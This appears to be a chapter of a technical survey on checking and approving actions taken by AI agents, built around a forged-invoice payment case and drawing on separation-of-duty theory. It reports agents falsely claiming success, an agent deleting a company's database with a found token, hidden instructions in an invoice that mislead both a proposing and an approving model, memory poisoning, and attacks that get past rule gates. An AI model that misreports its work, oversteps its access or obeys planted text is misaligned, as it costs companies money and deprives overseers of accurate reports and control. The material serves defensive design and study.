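A judge's accuracy depends heavily on whether it reads the records or only the agent's account of its work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs from τ²-bench, the customer-service tasks that Sankar and colleagues used. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent claimed success at the end, for example by confirming a refund that did not exist. Advani gave five language models a sample of the transcripts and measured how well they separated these false claims from real successes. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a judge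 rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success, so guessing scores 0.5.

No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that the classifier rated most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% using the best judge's ratings. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, a transcript cannot show whether a refund reached the database.

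*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how access to tools affects a judge's accuracy, using 516 results from 155 tasks. For the database, file and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, then let the judge inspect it with tools. They scored judges by F1, which combines the share of accepted runs that were successes with the share of successes that the judge accepted. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

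The gains were smaller on Postgres databases, which most resemble a ledger. GPT-5 mini rose from 65.5 to 67.3 there, and DeepSeek from 66.3 to 72.7. GPT-5 mini's score is poor, because a judge that approved everything would score about 67 on a set split evenly between successes and failures, and Shi and colleagues aimed for close to that split. More reasoning did not reliably help either judge.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules for evidence. After an agent finishes, the verifier turns the request into a list of requirements and looks for evidence in files, databases and the screen. Ordinary code labels each piece of evidence. A database query counts as "attested", while the agent's own message that it has finished counts as "asserted" and can never establish that a requirement was met. The code also rejects any finding that cites a check the verifier did not run.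 The verifier can confirm a requirement from one reading of stored data, but it reports failure only if two separate checks contradict the requirement. It abstains if the evidence is inconclusive.

Sun and colleagues tested this on phone, desktop and scientific software. The verifier accepted 5.4% to 13.9% of failed runs. A judge that read a fixed selection of observations accepted 15.4% to 27.9%, and scripts that a model wrote to inspect the data accepted 16.9% to 25.9%. Part of the improvement came from abstaining, since the verifier reached a decision on only 70% to 82% of runs. It also had generous access, and on the phone tasks it could read everything the benchmark's own checker could.

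These results are good enough to make a model judge useful, but they don't satisfy C1. Even on an identical saved copy of the phone, separate passes by the verifier sometimes disagreed, and Sun and colleagues treat a disagreement as an abstention. Code that adds up a ledger has no such problem. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, a judge that approves every payment is 99.9% accurate and finds nothing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore recommends measuring how often a judge accepts the agent's actual errors. If $W$ is a wrong result and $V$ is the judge's acceptance, the share of all results that are wrong and get through is

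$$\Pr(W)\,\Pr(V \mid W)$$

An attacker can raise both factors. Suppose a judge misses 7.7% of forged payments, the lowest rate Sun and colleagues measured on phones, and its misses are independent. An attacker who sends 20 forged invoices then has about an 80% chance of getting at least one past it. The chance could be much higher, because the 7.7% comes from agents that failed by accident, whereas an attacker could practise on a copy of the same model until they found wording that worked. Advani tried a mild version of this by rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style. This changed roughly 20% to 25% of verdicts for both the judges and the trained classifiers. An attacker's text can also reach a judge through the records if the agent has copied the invoice's wording into a payment note.

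A person who counts chairs in a storeroom can make mistakes, as a model can, but the count gives the company evidence from outside its records. A model that reads only those records gives an opinion on evidence the company already has. The company can still use that opinion as an extra warning of problems, as long as the model's approval never replaces a check that code or a person could make.

False alarms limit how much a company can rely on validators. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier that ran at the end of simulated retail tasks rejected 83 of 137 wrong outcomes and 16 of 92 correct ones. At that false-alarm rate, a company with 10,000 correctly handled invoices would have to review more than 1,700 of them.

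### Rollback, correction and lost money

Clark and Wilson's nine rules do not cover what to do when an IVP finds an error, but Ruthberg and Polk recorded that participants in the 1989 workshop listed recoverability as an objective. How much a company can recover depends mostly on when the check fails.

If a check fails before the database makes a change final, the database can discard the change. This is a rollback, and afterwards the ledger is as it was. Once the bank has sent the money, a rollback makes things worse. Deleting the forged payment from the ledger would restore this equation:

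$$50{,}000 = 4{,}200 + 45{,}800$$

The books would balance, but the bank would still hold only $45,800. The company should instead leave the payment in the ledger and add a compensating entry, which restores the debt to the vendor and records the theft as a loss:

$$45{,}800 = 4{,}200 + 41{,}600$$

The ledger now matches both the bank's and the vendor's records. The entry corrects the company's records but doesn't recover any money, and the company still has to pay the vendor.

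Compensation outside the ledger is less certain. The company can ask its bank to recall the transfer, but the bank may refuse or the account may be empty. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permissions, can fail and may not reverse every consequence. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that policies allowing an action should also state how to compensate for it, but concedes that nobody can unsend an email. It adds that agents working at the same time complicate any reversal. If a second agent has already spent a refund that the first agent must return, undoing one action means dealing with both.

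Sometimes the company doesn't know whether there is anything to reverse. Suppose `pay_invoice` contacts the bank and gets an error message. The bank may have rejected the payment, or it may have sent the money and the reply was lost. An agent that tries again could pay the vendor twice. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique number attached to the request so that the bank can recognise a repeat. This works only if the bank keeps a record of the keys, which the company cannot do on the bank's behalf.

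Few agent systems address any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Transactions for agents

Databases group changes into transactions that take effect either completely or not at all, a property called atomicity. Clark and Wilson's well-formed transaction must be atomic, but atomicity is not enough. Unless someone has added a constraint that forbids it, a database will complete a transaction that subtracts $4,200 from cash and leaves the debt unchanged, so preventing this error depends on certifying the procedure.

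*Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task. The task's effects become final only if the task meets its conditions and preserves all the stated invariants. Otherwise the system reverses the effects or compensates for them.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built a runtime (the software that carries out an agent's tool calls) that treats effects differently depending on whether it can undo them. It holds back changes that can wait, such as edits to local files. It makes reversible changes at once and compensates for them if the task fails. It also holds irreversible effects, such as emails and bank transfers, and tells the agent that they are queued. If an agent must enter an invoice, pay it and email a confirmation, and the first step fails, the runtime sends neither the payment nor the email. The runtime also waits until earlier work on the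 same records has finished, which prevents two payments from overwriting each other's cash balance.

In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid messages, Atomix released all the valid messages and none of the invalid ones. This result required a developer to have labelled the messages as irreversible. In another test, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Agents with Atomix completed 17 of 30 retail tasks (57%) without duplicates or leftover changes, while six other methods did so for at most 7% of tasks. A simpler method that restores a saved state and replays the work did so for 16 tasks, so the test shows no advantage for Atomix over that method.

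Atomix lets developers attach a check on whether an action makes sense, but Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that the runtime makes that judgment itself. Without such a check, Atomix would hold the forged payment in its queue, confirm that nothing conflicts with it, and then send the $4,200 to the thief.

In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the runtime does more of the judging. The agent works on a private copy of the files, and an outbox holds its messages and other outside effects. The runtime records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. At the end it checks the whole task against the company's policy, and only then makes the file changes permanent and releases what the outbox holds. In the paper's example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message for colleagues. Each step looks ordinary, but the recorded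 links show that the message derives from text containing the key.

Chen and colleagues wrote 45 tasks in which an agent would break a policy. Without protection, the agent did so in every case. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 of the violations before any harm, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues designed the violations to exercise the kind of rule Cordon enforces, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle other attacks. The recovery tests are more informative. After a failed step, Cordon restored the files completely in all 15 trials, taking a median of about 4 milliseconds. Resetting the files with Git, the standard version-control program, left a median of 73 differences.

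When the test approved every request, the tasks took 23% longer on average, including the wait for approval. Whether Cordon would stop the forged invoice depends on whether the policy restricts which accounts the agent may pay.

Neither runtime's final check can include the comparison with the vendor's statement, because the vendor can report a missing payment only after the company believes it has paid. To get some of that evidence earlier, the company could send one cent to a new account before paying it. It could then call the vendor, using a number from the company's own files, to ask whether the money arrived.

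### What the log must record

Rule C4 requires the log to contain enough information to reconstruct each operation. For an ordinary program, the input and the program's version are often enough, because running it again on the same data gives the same result. A language model may produce a different call when run again, so the log has to include both the model's input and its actual output.

| What to record | In the case of the forged invoice | What an investigator can learn |
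|---|---|---|
| The call and the tool's response | `pay_invoice` with its three arguments | Which action ran |
| The text the model had read | The clerk's request and the forged email | What could have influenced the call |
| The source of each argument | The account number came from the email | Which value the attacker supplied |
| The authority for the call | The clerk's login and any approval, with its time and scope | Who allowed the payment |
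| Versions of the model, tool and policy | The versions in use on March 3 | Which certification applied |
| The change to the records | The unpaid balance fell from $4,200 to zero | Which entry to correct |
| The outside effect | The destination, the idempotency key and the bank's confirmation | Whether the money left and whether a retry is safe |
| Later checks and repairs | The mismatch on March 31 and the compensating entry | What the company has already corrected |

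Chen and colleagues record most of these items while the task runs instead of relying on the model's memory or its explanation of what it did. Under Sun and colleagues' rules, the apology from the agent that deleted PocketOS's database would count only as asserted evidence. The gate and the tools should write the log, and the model should have no way to alter it.

The links between actions and their sources also reduce the work needed after a false record is discovered. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the company learns that a false account number was in its registry for three weeks, it can then list the payments that used that number instead of reviewing every payment.

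Validators can detect some violations only from a log of the run. Advani cites Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), who found that 27% to 78% of the runs a benchmark had counted as successes broke a required procedure. An agent might pay the right vendor the right amount without a required second signature. The ledger would be the same with or without the signature, so only a log that includes approvals can reveal the omission.

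An append-only log protects entries from later changes, but it cannot show calls that bypass the gate. An agent that finds a bank password and uses it directly leaves no entry. The nightly IVP should therefore compare the log with the bank's list of transfers, because a transfer without a matching entry means that someone paid without going through the gate.

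## When are the proposer and the approver separate enough?

In 1987, Clark and Wilson divided a purchase among several people so that the records would match what happened unless some of them conspired. They accepted that exception, and suggested assigning people to each job at random so that a dishonest employee could not count on working with an accomplice.

In the invoice system, the proposer is the model that requests a payment. The approver is whatever decides whether the payment runs, which could be code in the gate, a second language model or a person. Two clerks who want to steal together must agree on a plan and keep it secret, but two language models can let the same theft through without communicating, because one email can mislead both or because both learned the same mistake in training. So even if nobody conspires, a company that uses agents needs a reason to believe that the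 approver will be right when the proposer is wrong.

### Separating people by job or by invoice

In static separation of duty, the simplest kind, each employee may perform only certain steps. Clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers check them against the order and the delivery, and supervisors authorize payment. Nash and Poland's *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990) pointed out that real offices are less rigid. When invoices pile up, an idle purchasing officer helps to enter them, and a supervisor may check an especially complicated one. But a well-run office never lets purchasing officers check invoices they entered themselves.

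Nash and Poland therefore proposed a dynamic rule, which depends on what has already happened to each invoice. A user may perform a step if they have permission for that kind of step and have performed no other step on the same invoice. Each invoice carries a label with a space for every step, where the system records the name of the user who performed it. An officer who entered invoice 9304 can check invoice 9305 but not 9304.

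Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, described a similar method that he had first published two years earlier. He called the rule attached to each document a transaction control expression. It starts as a list of who may do what and becomes a history as people fill it in. His example is a voucher, the form a company uses to authorize a cheque:

| Step | Who may do it at the start | After Tom and Dick have acted |
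|---|---|---|
| Prepare the voucher | Any clerk | Tom |
| Approve the voucher | Any supervisor | Dick |
| Issue the cheque | Any clerk | Any clerk except Tom |

Sandhu attached the history to the voucher because a voucher passes through about a dozen steps at most. A ledger account may receive hundreds of entries, and a company with a few dozen clerks could not find a new person for each one. In his design, an account therefore changes only as a side effect of a step on a voucher. Clark and Wilson had thought dynamic separation too difficult to require, and Sandhu disagreed. However, in *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights*, Ammann and Sandhu (1992) had to extend an existing formal model of access rights before it could express such rules satisfactorily.

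People will soon bypass a rule that stops work. Nash and Poland gave the example of a lunch break when the only authorized person present has already handled the invoice. They warned that if the system blocks the next step, somebody will borrow a password. They proposed letting a second authorized employee redo the earlier step and take responsibility for it, like crossing out a signature on a form and signing again. A company that uses agents will face the same temptation, since giving the agent a supervisor's login would clear the backlog at once.

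Nash and Poland also described the RGL250, a sealed hand-held device for authorizing payments between banks or between branches of the same bank. Several thousand were in use. A clerk typed in the payment, and two officers read it on the device's screen and approved it. The device then calculated a code that proved to the recipient that the payment was genuine. Every payment needed one officer from a Green team and one from a Yellow team. Each morning, managers activated one or two officers per team, which made a conspiracy harder to arrange.

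The clerk needed no password, which broke Clark and Wilson's rule E3. Auditors accepted this because the officers were responsible for the accuracy of whatever they approved. A language model could take the clerk's place, because the device's security depended on two officers who read the actual instruction and could refuse it, not on who typed the payment.

Both dynamic rules compare names, which can be misleading when the parties are programs. Suppose one agent account enters invoice 9304 and another approves it. The label shows two different names, so the system permits the payment. But if both accounts run the same model on the same email, the company is relying on a single judgement.

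Sandhu anticipated part of this problem. He argued that even when programs make the decisions, a company should use three separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a cheque, and no one programmer should be allowed to modify all three. Some of his contemporaries thought a single program could handle all three steps. Sandhu's rule moves the separation from the people who use the programs to the people who build them, and the builders of a language model include the company that trained it.

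### Credentials, inputs and failures

Two software components can share credentials, inputs or failures, and each kind of sharing weakens the separation in its own way.

If the agent can use the approver's credentials, it can approve its own payment. It might find the approver's key on a disk, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database found a token. It might also have permission to start the approver with instructions it chooses. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an industry analyst's warning that a person cannot approve their own request, but agents can by routing it through each other.

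Separate credentials do not help if both components base their decisions on the same false information. Components with different information may still make the same mistakes if the same company trained both models, or if different companies trained them on much the same text. The table compares six ways of approving the payment from the forged invoice.

| Approver | Credentials | Inputs | Failures |
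|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked "are you sure?" | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| The same model under another account | Separate | Shared | Shared |
| Another company's model, reading the same email | Separate | Shared | Partly shared |
| Another company's model, reading only the clerk's request and the vendor registry | Separate | Mostly separate | Partly shared |
| Code that compares the account with the registry | Separate | Separate, if nobody copied the registry entry from the email | Mostly separate |
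| A person who telephones the vendor on a known number | Separate | Separate | Mostly separate |

### How often both miss the same forgery

Let $p$ be the share of forged invoices that fool the proposer and $q$ the share that would fool the approver. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that fools both is $pq$. In general it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = pq + r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two components' misses. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same forgeries. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each component scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the covariance of the two scores is $P(\text{both miss}) - pq$, and $r$ is that covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$.

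Suppose each component misses 10% of forgeries. With $r = 0$, both miss 1%. With $r = 0.5$, they both miss

$$0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$$

or 5.5%. With $r = 1$, they both miss 10%, so the approver adds nothing.

The approver matters only when the proposer has already failed. With $r = 0.5$, the proposer misses 10% of forgeries and both miss 5.5%, so the approver misses 55% of the forgeries that get past the proposer. A company that tested the approver on its own would measure a miss rate of 10% and greatly overestimate its protection.

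The difference grows with repeated attempts. If an attacker sends 20 forged invoices and outcomes are independent across invoices, the chance that at least one gets through is about 18% when $r = 0$ and about 68% when $r = 0.5$. Reducing the correlation can also help more than improving the approver. Halving the approver's miss rate to 5% lowers the joint rate from 5.5% to 3.8%, while halving $r$ instead lowers it to 3.3%.

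### Do different models make different mistakes?

Several researchers have measured $r$, or something close to it, on other tasks, but apparently nobody has measured it for forged invoices. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models as judges on the same set of about 1,000 items. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603 across pairs. If the proposer and approver each missed 10% of forgeries, with a correlation of 0.391 between their errors, 4.5% of forgeries would get past both.

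The correlation also shows how little a larger panel adds. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar{\phi}$, the number of independent judges that would be worth as much is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In about half of the shared mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction that was not there.

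*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) examines how an average can hide an approver's value in a few important cases. Calling the vendor adds almost nothing when an ordinary invoice names the usual account, but it may be the only check that works when the account is new. A company that averaged over all its invoices might conclude that the calls were a waste of time.

Even models from different companies tend to make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong answers. On another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate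 models, even when their companies and designs differed.

These percentages measure how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, not how often both are wrong, so they are not values of $r$. An approver that says yes or no to a forged invoice has only one wrong answer to choose. Another of Kim and colleagues' results applies more directly. When they used one model to grade others, it gave weaker models better marks than they deserved, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. An approver that accepts a proposer's mistake for the same reason would increase $r$.

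Kim and colleagues studied models that are now old, but newer tests have found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found six that all four answered wrongly. The models tended to be confident in their shared mistakes. The sample is small, so it shows only that models from different companies can share such mistakes.

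A payment system could give every judge a veto instead of using a majority vote, so that a forgery gets through only if all of them miss it. But on 71% of the items, at least one of the nine judges was wrong, so a panel that disagreed as often about genuine invoices would block many of them. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a more practical use of a panel. It estimates when judges are likely to miss the same false claims, and checks those acceptances against an outside source. For an invoice, that source could be the vendor registry or a telephone call.

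### One email, two readers

Suppose the forged invoice contains a hidden sentence saying that the vendor has changed banks and that the financial controller confirmed the new account by telephone. The proposer reads it and requests a payment to account 5550-1893. The company has told the approver, a different model under a different account, to check the request against the invoice. The approver reads the same sentence, finds that the account matches and approves the payment, so the forged invoice gets past both models without any collusion between them.

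A shared input produces a correlation even if the two models decide independently once they have read it. Suppose 90% of forgeries are crude and fool each model 2% of the time, while 10% are skilful and fool each model 82% of the time. Each model then misses 10% of forgeries overall, as before. Both miss

$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.82^2 \approx 0.068$$

or 6.8%, which corresponds to $r \approx 0.64$. The attacker also doesn't have to send a typical mixture. Someone who discovers which forgeries are the skilful kind can send only those, and both models will then miss 67% of them. An $r$ that a company measures on ordinary mistakes may therefore be much too low for an attack.

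The obvious remedy is to show the approver only the clerk's request, the proposed call and the vendor's entry in the registry, and not the email. The approver would then have no hidden sentence to obey, and it would see that the account in the call differs from the one in the registry. For the same reason, Clark and Wilson wanted one person to order the goods and another to sign for the delivery.

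A shielded approver that cannot read the invoice cannot notice that the proposer misread $1,200 as $12,000, unless it has the purchase order or another source for the amount. Text can also reach the approver through the call. If `pay_invoice` accepted a free-text note, the proposer could copy the attacker's sentence into the note, and the approver would read it. Seip and colleagues made a similar point about values whose names contain a message to the checker. The call should therefore contain only short values of known types, such as account numbers and amounts, but ordinary code could then make most of the comparison.

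### Code as the approver

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that only code should have the power to approve, because nothing in the text a language model reads proves where each part came from. Any marker of a trusted instruction is itself text, so an attacker can imitate it. A model that has learned to tell trusted instructions from other text relies on how the text looks, which an attacker can change.

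They state as a theorem that if a system decides what counts as an instruction only from the content of the stream, some text has a nonzero probability of making the model treat an attacker's words as an instruction. They apply the same conclusion to a second model that guards the first, if both read the same stream.

The theorem has only a sketch of a proof, and a chance "above zero" could be one in ten or one in a billion. It therefore supports the claim that a model's approval isn't a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the approval is worthless. It also doesn't cover an approver that never receives the attacker's text.

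In their design, the model chooses from a finite list of action types and fills in the details, and a gate of ordinary code then allows or denies the action. The gate also considers the user's identity and labels on the data, which come from trusted code. Deciding what the gate should deny is the difficult part, as it is with the gates that Sankar and colleagues proved correct. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that such a gate is hard to design and cannot prevent harm from actions the user is allowed to take. They propose that a good gate should block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, but report no experiments.

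An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes the same case for working developers. In its example, an agent may approve invoices of up to $50,000 from registered vendors, but needs a person's consent above $10,000. An attacker can persuade the agent to approve an invoice for $1.2 million, but the code rejects it because it exceeds the limit. That check always has a definite answer, unlike the open-ended problem of deciding whether an email is deceptive.

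A second model used as the checker has the same vulnerability as the first if it reads the same email. If it reads only the call and the registry, it has weaknesses of its own, but the attacker has much less room to exploit them. The article therefore goes too far when it says that using a second model brings back exactly the same vulnerability.

Rules also have a serious weakness because they check the form of an action, not its meaning. O'Reilly's article opens with an example. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma showed that they could make an agent on Salesforce's platform send customer data to an outside server. The server's address was on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses, but its registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. A rule that allowed data to go only to trusted addresses would have approved the transfer.

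The $4,200 forgery in the invoice system is below both of O'Reilly's limits. A rule that compares accounts would catch it, but no rule in the example would stop the agent from paying a real vendor for goods that arrived broken. Somebody would have to read the correspondence to learn about the dispute. O'Reilly's article acknowledges that some decisions, such as whether an email is an attempt at fraud, are purely matters of judgement. It recommends limiting the damage from those decisions by making actions reversible and asking a person about the expensive ones.

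A company can use both kinds of approver if the model can only add refusals. The code first rejects everything the rules forbid. The model then looks for problems the rules do not describe, such as a vendor's complaint that contradicts the invoice, and can stop a payment or send it to a person. It cannot permit anything the code has rejected, so fooling it leaves the company no worse off than with the code alone. However, using both can delay more genuine payments. If the code wrongly stops 2% of genuine invoices and the model 5%, together they may stop as many as 7%.

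### A second model as the approver

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, measured how well a model could screen out dangerous text for agents that save notes and use them in later sessions. An attacker can plant a false instruction in a web page or email, and the agent may save it in its own words and act on it weeks later.

Louck tested eight models, using each one as both the agent and the judge of what the agent remembered. The attacker's action ran in 31.2% of trials without a defense and in 10.6% with the judge, but the improvement varied greatly between models. On GPT-5, the judge flagged nothing and the attacks succeeded as often as without it.

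He then had three models score each memory from 0 to 100 for signs of an attack, and varied the score at which the system blocked an action:

| Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions that ran |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 3.7% | 33.3% |
| 18.5% | 85.2% |
| 25.9% | 100% |

The only setting that blocked every attack also blocked every legitimate action. Louck attributes this to the agent's rewriting, which makes planted and genuine notes look equally harmless. The figures are approximate because they come from only 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions. The judge was also barely separate from the agent, since it was the same model and was given only the text it was judging. The test is therefore weak evidence about how a different model with access to the vendor registry would perform.

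### A person as the approver

A person can understand a dispute, notice that an invoice looks odd and telephone the vendor, but people are slow and their attention is limited. If one invoice in a thousand is forged, a clerk who must approve each payment will click "yes" 999 times for each time "no" is right. Doshi and colleagues warn that people stop reading frequent requests. The company can ask the clerk only about payments above a threshold, but an attacker who knows the threshold will stay below it.

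The person's information matters as much as their attention. If the approval screen shows the agent's summary, "Pay $4,200 to the vendor for invoice 9304", the clerk learns only what the agent believes. The officers who used the RGL250 read the actual payment on the device. For an agent, the equivalent would be a screen that trusted code fills in, showing account 5550-1893 beside the registered account and stating that they differ. (The approval must also apply only to the payment on the screen.)

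Many agents ask the user who gave them a task to confirm their actions. If a clerk tells an agent to pay an invoice and then confirms the payment, the clerk can catch the agent's mistake. But the clerk has taken part in two steps, which Nash and Poland's rule forbids, and a dishonest clerk could use the agent to pay a cousin. Preventing that requires a second employee to confirm the payment, however careful the agent is.

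### Two independent sources for one account number

Louck's own defense is TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable). Its central rule requires two independent parties to support a value before the agent can act on it. Louck names Clark and Wilson's separation of duty as an ancestor of this rule.

Suppose an attacker emails the company that a vendor has changed banks, and the agent saves a note with the new account. TMA-NM labels the note as coming from outside when the agent saves it. The label stays even if the agent summarizes the note or passes it through a trusted tool that repeats it. Three weeks later, the clerk asks the agent to pay the vendor, and the agent proposes the account from the note. Code lets the payment run only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm that account, or if the user authorizes this exact payment. Further emails from the attacker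 repeating the new number would not count as confirmation.

Louck defines two sources as independent if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to different administrative domains and have no common source of data. A company's internal registry and a bank's confirmation service qualify, but two services from the same vendor do not. This is stricter than the dynamic rules of 1990, which required only two different names.

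He tested the difference with three models by giving an attacker control of some of the trusted sources. No attack succeeded when the attacker controlled only one source. When the attacker controlled two sources in the same domain, 67% of attacks succeeded against a version that only counted sources, and none succeeded against a version that also compared their domains. When the two sources were in different domains, 67% succeeded against both versions. None of these attacks succeeded when three sources were required, but a person would then need to confirm more legitimate payments.

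In the main comparison, undefended agents carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised where the text came from. With TMA-NM, both figures were zero, and every legitimate action with two confirmations still ran. The zeros follow from the rule, because the code refuses any unconfirmed outside value, no matter what the model proposes. They show that the software implements the rule on Louck's own benchmark.

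The guarantee also depends on correct labels and a complete record of dependencies. If a clerk copied 5550-1893 from the forged email into the registry last month, the registry entry would match the attacker's number. Two banks' services might also rely on the same undisclosed data supplier. Louck acknowledges that such hidden dependencies remain a risk. It is also unclear how often a company would have two suitable sources for a routine payment. When a vendor really changes banks, the registry will still contain the old account, so a person will have to confirm the new one.

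### An experiment with separated roles

Jing built and tested a system that separates four roles for an agent that operates a Windows computer. A planner proposes an action, a gate checks it against 17 rules, an executor runs approved actions, and an auditor later reviews the log. Jing named the design after an imperial Chinese system in which separate departments drafted, reviewed and carried out decrees. The gate is ordinary code, so it makes the same decision about an action whichever model proposed it.

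The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get past the rules, 31 attempts to misuse or alter an approved action, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight versions of the system, adding protections in stages. The table shows four of these versions. Of the attempts to get past the rules, 117 could actually have run, and the attack figures come from those.

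| Version | Attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| A simple gate that examines the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox is an operating-system restriction on which files the agent's programs can change. Adding it reduced the success rate from 30.8% to 7.7%, though Jing does not credit this to the separation of roles. In a separate test on real software, removing the sandbox allowed 45 of 88 commands to run that it had previously stopped. The sandbox works well as an extra approver because it fails differently from the gate, which checks a description of an action before it runs. The sandbox limits what the action can do, however it is described.

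The sandbox also caused all the refusals of ordinary tasks. For example, the gate allowed work in the temporary folder, but the sandbox did not. Matching their permissions might remove some of these refusals. The 11.1% refusal rate, six tasks out of 54, is above the 5% limit that Bhattarai and Vu propose, but with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

Jing also tested language models as approvers. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were told to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then judged 150 of the cases five times each. They permitted 89.8%, 94.9% and 100% of the attempts to get past the rules, respectively, and almost never stopped an ordinary task. Even at the setting that should make answers most consistent, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

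Those permission rates look worse than they are. An approver could allow an action, refuse it or ask for a person's approval, and Jing counted asking as allowing, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request. GPT-6 Astra never refused, but it asked for approval, as its instructions required, in about a third of its answers across all the cases. With an attentive person answering these requests, the models would have stopped more attacks. Jing applied the same assumption to the gate, so the comparison is consistent in that respect, but the gate also faced a larger set of cases.

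The result for the complete system has limits too. One author designed the system, wrote the benchmark and ran the tests, all on a single computer. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real one, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, since none of those five were among the attacks the simulation had predicted would succeed. The 7.7% also covers only attempts to get past the rules. A broader measure of dangerous actions wrongly allowed was still 23.0% for the complete system.

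The auditor's independence depended on the log. When two programs wrote to it at once, about 10% of entries disappeared without warning, and with eight programs the loss rose to 31%. Even an auditor with separate credentials and perfect judgement would have missed whatever the lost entries recorded. Jing fixed the problem with a lock that lets one program write at a time.

The experiment did not compare separated roles with a single program applying the same rules, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the separation. Jing also excluded collusion between agents, as Clark and Wilson had excluded collusion between people.

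## How is an approval tied to the action that runs?

Separation of duty can fail even when the proposer and the approver in the invoice system are fully independent. Suppose a supervisor approves $4,200 for invoice 9304, payable to the vendor's registered account, 7720-4416. If the agent can then send the money to 5550-1893 instead, only the agent has agreed to the payment that runs. Separation of duty also fails if the agent uses one approval for two payments, or if somebody changes the vendor's record after the supervisor has read it.

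The RGL250 avoided this problem because the officers read the payment on the same sealed device that calculated its code. An agent often asks for approval in one program and acts through another, sometimes much later. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws, all since fixed, from the agent products Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. In 12, the product ran something the approval had not covered, such as a command with arguments that the approval screen had left out. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a relevant change, for example when somebody rewrote a script after it was approved but before it ran. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the collection shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

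Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten programs that run agents and call their tools. Of the eight they could test for changes to a call after its approval, four allowed other code or a stored history to change the call.

### One written form for each payment

Before anyone approves a call, the gate should put it into a **canonical form**, so that each action has exactly one written version. A model may write the amount as 4200, 4200.00 or 4.2e3 and list the arguments in any order. These all describe the same payment, but a program that compares text would treat them as different. The gate also adds facts that should not come from the model, such as who made the request. The canonical form might look like this:

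```
tool:           pay_invoice
invoice:        9304
account:        7720-4416
amount:         4200.00 USD
requested by:   clerk-07
vendor record:  version 7
```

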